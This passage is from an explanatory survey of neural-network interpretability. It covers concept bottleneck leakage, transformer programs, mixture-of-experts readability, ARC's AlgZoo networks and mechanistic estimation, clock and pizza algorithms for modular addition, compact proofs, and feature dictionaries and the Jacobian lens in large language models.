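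Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with a concepts-task score, which compares how much information a predicted concept gives about the answer with how much the true concept gives. In the waterbird example, the true concept gives 0 bits. The predicted value determines the answer for the long-beaked half of the birds and gives no information about the others, so it gives 0.5 bits on average. A similar score measures how much information one concept gives about another. Across models, these scores were good predictors of how performance changed when people corrected the concepts.

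A model can have a low score even if its concepts don't explain its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once. The concepts-task score was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A reviewer could trust its concept values but would learn little from them about why it gave its answer.

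The concept embedding model, one of the richer designs, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. It is often as accurate as a network without a bottleneck, but Parisini and colleagues found that this accuracy comes mainly from extra task information in those lists. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that such models may be harder to interpret than ordinary concept bottleneck models.

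The strictest way to prevent leakage is to train the modules independently and allow only 0 and 1 as concept values. Parisini and colleagues say that, by definition, such a model can't leak. Binary values alone are not enough, because joint training could still make the encoder output the wrong value for a concept whenever that improves the answer.

Strict bottlenecks can also make a model less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, but the concepts describe only the local tumour. A concept such as tumour grade may therefore come to carry hidden clues about spread. Some designs avoid this by giving the second module a separate path from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026)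 treats this path as another form of leakage, but notes that removing it can make answers much worse. Adding the missing concept would be better for the reviewer, if the input and the training labels allow it.

### Transformers that convert to code

A transformer program is a transformer that researchers can convert into ordinary Python code after training. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced the design in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream, so variables don't mix. An attention head either copies a value from one position or adds up the values from all positions that match a rule. The neuron layers become lookup tables.

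A reviewer reads a component's code, which might contain a rule such as "if the token is 4, count the positions that contain 4". Nobody chooses this rule in advance, but the code shows exactly what the component computes.

Converting a network into a program can go wrong. Training starts with mixtures of possible rules and gradually forces each component to settle on one. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), a network for addition got 90.5% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted at the same point in training got only 14.2% right. A reviewer therefore has to test the extracted program rather than rely on the network's score.

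Lee and colleagues trained programs for nine small tasks. Earlier studies had reported the share of output tokens that were correct, which can be high even when many whole answers are wrong. With the standard training, the best program for addition got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of whole answers. Different training examples and a larger network, among other changes, raised these figures to 94% and 76%.

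Another task was to list the distinct numbers in an input from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. One component had correctly counted four 4s. The program then multiplied this count by a learned weight for each possible answer, and the results changed the second answer from 3 to 4.

| Contribution to the second position | Score for "3" | Score for "4" |
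|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

A reviewer who checked only the counting component would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in how the program uses the count. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but not the whole ranking method. The program has 96 attention and neuron components and more than 2,000 lines of Python.

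### Experts in large language models

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large layer of neurons with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts and adds up their outputs:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here x is the input, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and each g is a weight set by the router. This design is meant to save computation, since most experts don't run for any given token. A reviewer can examine which tokens the router sends to an expert and what the expert adds to the residual stream.

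In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts are readable. Across 12 language models, they found that single neurons inside experts matched concepts more closely than neurons in dense networks did. They then had a language model describe several hundred experts, each from the 20 texts in which that expert contributed most. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical and biological suffixes.

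In a detection test with 20 texts per expert, half of which had activated that expert, most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. A judge who always said yes would have an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1), so these scores are less impressive than they sound.

In a further test, a language model wrote sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to that word. But OLMoE, the model being tested, has 64 experts per layer and uses only eight per token, so almost any active expert would qualify. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time, while a randomly chosen expert would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens.

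In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) conclude instead that experts seem to be polysemantic too, each with several narrow jobs that are only loosely related. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one group. The 20 features spanned an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for random features.

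The two studies may disagree partly because Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions of experts on the experts' strongest contributions, while Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that helps predict the router's choice. A description based on the strongest cases can miss a component's other roles, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT.

Researchers can also remove experts to see what depends on them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose six groups of 16 experts that the router favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general knowledge, and fixed their criteria before removing any. A group counted as a module if two conditions held:

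- Removing it hurt its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did.
- It hurt every other subject at most a third as much as its own.

Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the prediction loss by 1.80 on Arabic text and by at most 0.43 on other languages. Most of the other groups also mattered for their own subject, but they affected other subjects too much or passed only under some ways of measuring. Arabic may be easier to separate because it has its own script. These results come from one model, so we can't tell from them how common such modules are.

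Removing experts can also have little effect. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, the loss rose by less than 0.083 on average, compared with 0.431 in the last layer. In three models, statistics such as how often the router uses an expert did not reliably predict how much removing it would matter for a given token.

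Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why the experts in a mixture-of-experts model may not match human categories. The router chooses experts by multiplying a token's activations by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations go to similar experts, whatever the subject of the text. They argue that understanding why an expert is active is at least as hard as understanding those activations.

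Giving experts roles or making them smaller may help, but neither guarantees that each expert has a clear function. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) suggests that assigned roles may not produce faithful explanations if the experts' representations overlap, and proposes penalizing that overlap during training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses experts that are each a single rank-one matrix, like the subcomponents in parameter decomposition. It identifies 15% of the experts as specialists in categories such as time, geography or finance.

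### When understanding the parts explains the whole

A reviewer who understands every module can work out what the whole network does only under certain conditions:

- **The interfaces are known.** The reviewer has to know which values a module can receive and return, and how later modules use them. Lee and colleagues found a program that correctly counted seven copies of a number but answered "six", because its list of possible answers stopped at six.
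- **There are no undeclared signals.** Everything that one module passes to another has to be part of its description. The waterbird model breaks this condition with the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.
- **Modules behave in combination as they do alone.** A "find" module might work perfectly when it receives only the word "llamas" but fail when the sentence also mentions eating.

Even if all three hold, the reviewer still has to work out the combined result, which may take a long time for a program of 2,000 lines. The Game of Life illustrated this difficulty, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) raises it for neural networks in general.

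Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, give a mathematical account of how parts form a whole. They draw a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Each box stands for a process and each wire for a variable. A separate mapping gives every box an actual function, such as a small trained network. If box f feeds into box g, the function of the combined diagram is

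⟦f then g⟧ = ⟦f⟧ then ⟦g⟧

where ⟦f⟧ means the function assigned to f. The diagram and its functions therefore determine exactly what the model computes, but they don't say what anything means to a person. Tull and colleagues define an interpretation as a further mapping from wires, boxes and values to human concepts. For example, a wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. This mapping can be partial, and in an ordinary neural network it often covers only the inputs and outputs.

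In the waterbird model, the functions combine correctly but the interpretation does not. The interpretation assigns the meaning "long beak" to both 0.9 and 0.8, but the second module produces different outputs for the two values. No rule about long beaks could produce both outputs, so any description of the second module in those terms must be wrong. Descriptions combine only if values with the same meaning lead to results with the same meaning.

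Tull and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that are possible when the parts of a diagram have meanings. If no path leads from one variable to another, the first cannot influence the second. In the waterbird model, the background can affect the answer only through the "long beak" wire, so limiting that wire to two values would limit any hidden signal to one bit. A reviewer can also replace part of the diagram, for example by correcting a concept, and calculate the effect.

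The strongest kind of explanation uses equations between diagrams, much as a proof in algebra replaces one expression with an equal one. Suppose a model has read that Alice is with Bob and that Bob is in the garden. If the reviewer has checked that the model treats "where is Alice?" as "where is Bob?" whenever the two are together, they can derive the answer "in the garden" without following every calculation. In a trained network, such equations may hold only approximately, and errors can build up. If five steps each hold in 95% of cases and fail independently, all five hold in only about 77%. Tull and colleagues leave open how to train networks with this structure.

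## Attempts to explain a whole tiny network

The smallest networks should be the easiest to explain completely, because a person can read every weight. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks for testing this. Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and performs a simple task. The largest one that the centre's researchers say they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into explaining one with 432 parameters and failed.

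### Finding the second-largest number

The researchers spent most of their time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 9, 7, the correct answer is "third". These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. If h is the list of hidden activations and x is the next number, each step calculates

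new h = ReLU(Wh + ux)

All hidden activations start at zero. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position, and the highest score is its answer:

scores = Vh

The networks have no biases. With d hidden neurons and n numbers, W has d² weights, u has d and V has n × d. A network with two neurons and two numbers therefore has 10 parameters (4 + 2 + 4), and one with 16 neurons and ten numbers has 432 (256 + 16 + 160). The test inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero.

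### A network with ten parameters

The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. The researchers built a network by hand that always finds it. If its two hidden neurons are p and q, each step calculates

new p = ReLU(x − p + q)

new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. With the numbers 3 and 5, p is 3 and q is 0 after the first step. After the second step, p is 5 − 3 = 2 and q is still 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers a and b, the network ends with p = ReLU(b − a) and q = ReLU(a − b), so each neuron measures how far one number exceeds the other.

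The trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy values. When a is positive, its neurons end up as

p = ReLU(b − αa)

q = ReLU(βa − b)

where α is at most 1 and β is at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is vq − wp, where v and w are positive. This difference should be positive when b is the smaller number. There are three cases:

- If b is below αa, only q is active, so the difference is positive and the answer is correct.
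- If b is above βa, only p is active, so the difference is negative and the answer is again correct.
- If b is between αa and βa, both are active, and the difference is (αw + βv)a − (w + v)b.

In the last case, the answer is always correct only if the multipliers of a and b are equal. They can be equal even if the weights aren't tidy. For example, if α is 0.5, β is 2, w is 2 and v is 1, the difference is 3a − 3b. In the trained network, the multipliers are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The same three cases arise when a is negative.

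The network therefore makes mistakes only when a and b are almost equal. If we plot every pair (a, b) on a plane, the mistakes lie in two thin wedges beside the line a = b. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full circle's 2π. Since the inputs are spread equally in all directions, the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

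### What counts as a full explanation

The Alignment Research Center takes explaining a network to mean estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, and calls such an estimate mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by one of its researchers, admits that the centre has no clear definition of the word. The usual rule is never to assume that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, someone could guess, without looking at any weights, that a network choosing among ten positions has an accuracy of 10%.

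The practical way to judge an estimate is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. The estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate, and a sample of 10,000 inputs would typically measure this to within about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a competing method would have to come equally close using no more than about 29 million. Because one estimate could be right by luck, the researchers propose averaging the squared error over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

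They also have a stricter standard, called surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained or has to check. Finding that a weight has the required sign costs one bit, since half of all random weights would have it. For the ten-parameter network, the bill is:

- 10 bits for the signs of the weights;
- 4 bits for whether each weight in W is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign;
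- 4 bits for which multiplier is larger in the four cases where only one neuron is active;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

The total is 40 bits. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the bits of selection that training needed to find the weights. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the multipliers nearly equal.

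Checking every case works here because there are only six. In the 432-parameter network, 16 neurons can each be on or off at each of ten steps, which gives an upper limit of 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. An explanation that covered a large share of them would take far more bits than the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network correctly finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5% of the time. The researchers reduced the number of cases by using approximate symmetries, which make several cases nearly identical. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, but they are less certain that it meets the stricter standard. The analysis also helped them build a better network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

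For the 432-parameter network, they looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons and together track the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 7 compare such a maximum with the latest number. With slightly rounded weights, the updates are

new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)

new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)

new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

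The table follows them through the list 3, 9, 7.

| Number read | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The sum of n2 and n4 is always the largest number so far. At the end, n7 is 2 because the maximum, 9, is 2 more than the latest number. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number before the latest one, which here is the 9, so its activation is 0. The difference between n6 and n7 shows that the 9 was the maximum. Neuron 1 similarly leaves out the number two places before the latest one.

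These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. The researchers built a network by hand that calculates all ten of them and is right 99% of the time. But it has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. They also didn't calculate how the small errors from rounding the weights would add up.

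Two readers reported further progress in comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the activations, though only about 95% for some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern and had not studied most of the other neurons.

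The other reader, Keane, found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so few neurons can be ignored. Setting every input except the largest two to zero raised accuracy to 100%. Keane described the hidden activations as moving along a spiral, with position on the spiral encoding position in the list. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps the network tell the largest number from the second-largest.

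A commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once those are fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix, but each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy has a different matrix, which makes 90 matrices for a list of ten. Neither reader had produced an accuracy estimate.

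### Estimates for random networks

The centre has made more progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. They aimed to estimate each network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

A single neuron's average output can be calculated from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without using any individual inputs. Suppose the neuron applies a ReLU to x1 + x2, where both inputs are independent standard normal numbers. Their sum is also normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 2. For a normal sum with average 0, the ReLU's average output is the square root of the variance divided by √(2π), which is about 0.56 here.

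Wu and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation layer by layer. After the first layer, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method also tracks numbers called cumulants. The first two orders give averages and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

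For networks with a fixed number of layers, they proved that sampling takes longer than their best method by a factor proportional to the width of the layers. The proof covers networks whose neurons use polynomial activation functions rather than ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

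This doesn't solve the 432-parameter network, because training creates specific patterns that the method isn't designed to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the centre to improve the estimates, adds that the methods break down as networks get deeper. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Hilton still described matching sampling on the tiny trained networks as surprisingly difficult.

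### Adding on a circle

Researchers have explained some much larger networks in more familiar terms, though not to the centre's standard. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network has about 226,000 parameters, based on its listed dimensions.

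The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at an angle of 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It then combines two numbers with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

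sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The score for each possible answer c is a sum of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

Such a term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. On a single circle with neighbouring numbers side by side, the number after the correct answer would score 0.998, almost as high. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which moving to the next number covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 positions. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the number after it about −2.0.

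Nanda and colleagues compared this account with the weights and activations. A formula with a single step size explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the loss by only 3%. When the researchers removed everything from the output scores except the components for the five circles, the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the circles made the loss much higher.

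This is strong evidence that the network uses the algorithm, and it shows why the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. A single type of formula describes hundreds of this network's neurons, whereas most of the 16 neurons in the *AlgZoo* network have no known formula. But the account of the larger network is approximate, and 79 of its neurons don't fit the formulas well. The researchers measured the account's success by running the network with parts replaced, rather than by deriving its accuracy from the weights.

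### A second algorithm for the same sums

A network can also add on a circle without using the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in one of these so that it could not depend on the input. The clock algorithm requires multiplying one number's cosine by another's, and this change removed the network's easiest way of doing that.

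That network found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. For a single circle, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

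The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the factor is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, so the network should be less confident about 10 + 3. The factor is 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single circle can't distinguish their sums.

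The network with fixed attention showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because each circle corrects some of the others' mistakes. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores on one circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. A reviewer who fitted only the clock formula might have taken 75% as fairly good support for the wrong algorithm.

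The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly its attention could vary with the input. Some networks may mix the two algorithms. Many used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the trained one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, including lines and three-dimensional curves, for future work.

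*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responds similarly to numbers about four apart, which narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and together the groups identify the sum. This account is compatible with the clock and pizza descriptions because it leaves out how each group does its calculation.

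### Multiplication and other groups

Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to use a much messier algorithm, with every possible step size. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this impression came from looking for the wrong pattern. Every nonzero number can be written as a power of a suitable base, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so their product is 2⁵, which is 2. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they found that the neurons formed clear groups and the network was again adding on a circle.

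Addition and multiplication of this kind both form groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order matters here, so rotations of a circle are not enough to represent the group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed that networks represent each element by a matrix and combine elements by multiplying their matrices, which generalises the rotations of the clock.

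Stander and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. One class might contain every rearrangement that moves the first object to the third place. A network can identify the result by combining information about many classes, without multiplying matrices. Both teams supported their accounts with evidence from weights and activations, so choosing between them required testing how much each account explains.

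### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The test turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some value. A good explanation should give a short proof that guarantees an accuracy not much lower than the real one.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether understanding how a network works can shorten a proof of its accuracy, using 151 small transformers that return the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, running a network on all 16.8 million lists proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network's attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. This proof only needs to check how much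 more attention each number attracts than the numbers below it, which takes a few thousand comparisons, and work out the worst case for whatever those comparisons leave open.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the many small errors left over when an explanation replaces the real weights with a simpler pattern. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction. The Alignment Research Center's estimates avoid this problem by treating such errors as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, but the estimates come with no guarantee.

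Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the test to the dispute about groups in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and combined it with parts of each. For rearrangements of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks they trained, but proving this took about a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, so although both teams had found real patterns, neither had explained enough to show why the networks work.

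### Several explanations for one behaviour

Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, and even the XOR task has more than one solution. The nine-parameter network described at the start counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. A second network is

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
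| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One hidden neuron detects when only the first input is on, and the other detects when only the second is on, so neither counts the inputs. The handmade *AlgZoo* network uses the same two comparisons to find the smaller of two numbers. The two XOR networks give the same outputs for all four input pairs in the table, but they can differ on other inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, the counting network returns 1 and this one returns 0.

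A single network can also have several explanations. Suppose a network contains both pairs of hidden neurons, averages the two pairs' outputs and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25. If we remove either pair, the other still contributes 0.5 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so all four answers stay correct. A search for the smallest working circuit could return either pair. A reviewer could describe that pair perfectly but would be wrong to conclude that the network uses only one method.

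Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, so they could list every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. They used the two usual methods. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The other is to start with a possible algorithm and look for parts of the network whose activations match its steps.

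Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. These explanations passed the tests that researchers commonly use, so passing them doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

Some of these disagreements matter more than others. The clock and the remainder theorem describe the same network at different levels of detail, so a reviewer can accept both. But the clock and the pizza make different predictions about which sums a network will find difficult, so at most one of them can be right about a given circle. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and every change to the network that anyone cares about, choosing between them may not matter. Méloux and colleagues raise this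 possibility, suggesting that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

Most people who study a network don't need to account for every weight. Nanda and colleagues used their approximate explanation to study how their network learned. It first memorised its examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to solve new ones. They measured how well the five circles alone could do the task and found that the general algorithm had been developing for thousands of training steps before the sudden improvement, which came as the network discarded what it had memorised. The 79 neurons that didn't fit the explanation didn't affect this conclusion. Gao and colleagues likewise predicted the mistakes of a bracket-counting network from a circuit that leaves out most of the network's connections.

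The Alignment Research Center's aims have also become less strict. It now focuses on matching the accuracy of sampling rather than on surprise accounting, because accurate estimates of rare failures would be useful even without a full understanding. A failure that happens once in a million inputs will probably never appear in 10,000 samples, so sampling on that scale can't measure it. On random networks, the centre's method sometimes estimated, with an error of less than 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than a similar amount of sampling could detect.

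For this purpose, however, the unexplained parts of a network matter a lot, because an explanation that covers 99% of the network's behaviour may leave out the weights that cause a one-in-a-million failure. The centre does not expect to solve this soon. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe the structure in a trained network and use it to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

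## How large networks compare

A large language model could be harder to understand than a small network because its individual parts are harder to interpret, because there are too many of them, or because they interact in too many ways to follow. Each problem needs a different remedy. More or faster reviewers would help if the only problem were the number of parts, but not if the parts had no clear meaning.

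### Whether single parts are harder to read

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people matched images to units about equally well in smaller and larger image networks, but the largest network had only 89 million parameters. Most of the evidence on commercial language models comes from learned features. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

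In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study a small 18-layer transformer and a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's features often represented richer abstractions than the small model's. In both models, the easiest features to label were those that respond to particular tokens, mostly in early layers, and those that make particular tokens more likely, mostly in late layers. Features in the middle layers took more work to label.

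The researchers could check some of their labels exactly, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they looked at how each feature responded to every sum, many of the labels they had based on ordinary example texts turned out to be wrong. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" responded specifically to adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. Nobody can list every case of a subject like refusing a request, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to find.

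Features can also be too narrow to match the concept a reviewer has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model predicts the word. Features in larger dictionaries were even narrower.

### Reading activations as words

A newer method gives a reviewer words directly, without a learned dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the residual stream that make a particular token more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool is called the Jacobian lens:

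1. At one layer, a program calculates how a tiny change in each channel of the residual stream would affect each channel at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones.
2. It averages these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J for that layer.
3. To read a list of activations h, it multiplies h by J, rescales the result and applies the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The reviewer reads the tokens with the highest scores.

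If U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, the calculation is

scores = U × rescaled(Jh)

Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect that depends on the particular text. Suppose one direction raises the score for "orange" by 2 in each of three texts, while a second direction raises it by 3 in one text, lowers it by 3 in another and has no effect in the third. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "orange".

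In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". In another experiment, they told the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

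No more than about 25 of these readable directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. But they have a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that these directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

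The model also uses information that the lens doesn't show. When the researchers asked it to continue a sentence that needed an adjective, it chose one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked which part of speech would come next. A reviewer who saw no grammatical terms could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using grammar.

The lens mainly shows a component's effect on the output, which is the third kind of knowledge about it. It doesn't explain how the model calculated "seven". It is also hard to read in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

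Large models contain some parts that people can understand, but neither study shows whether a typical part is harder to understand than one in a small network. Testing this would require giving reviewers the same task with comparable, randomly chosen parts from models of very different sizes.

### How long the work would take

The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years for one person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

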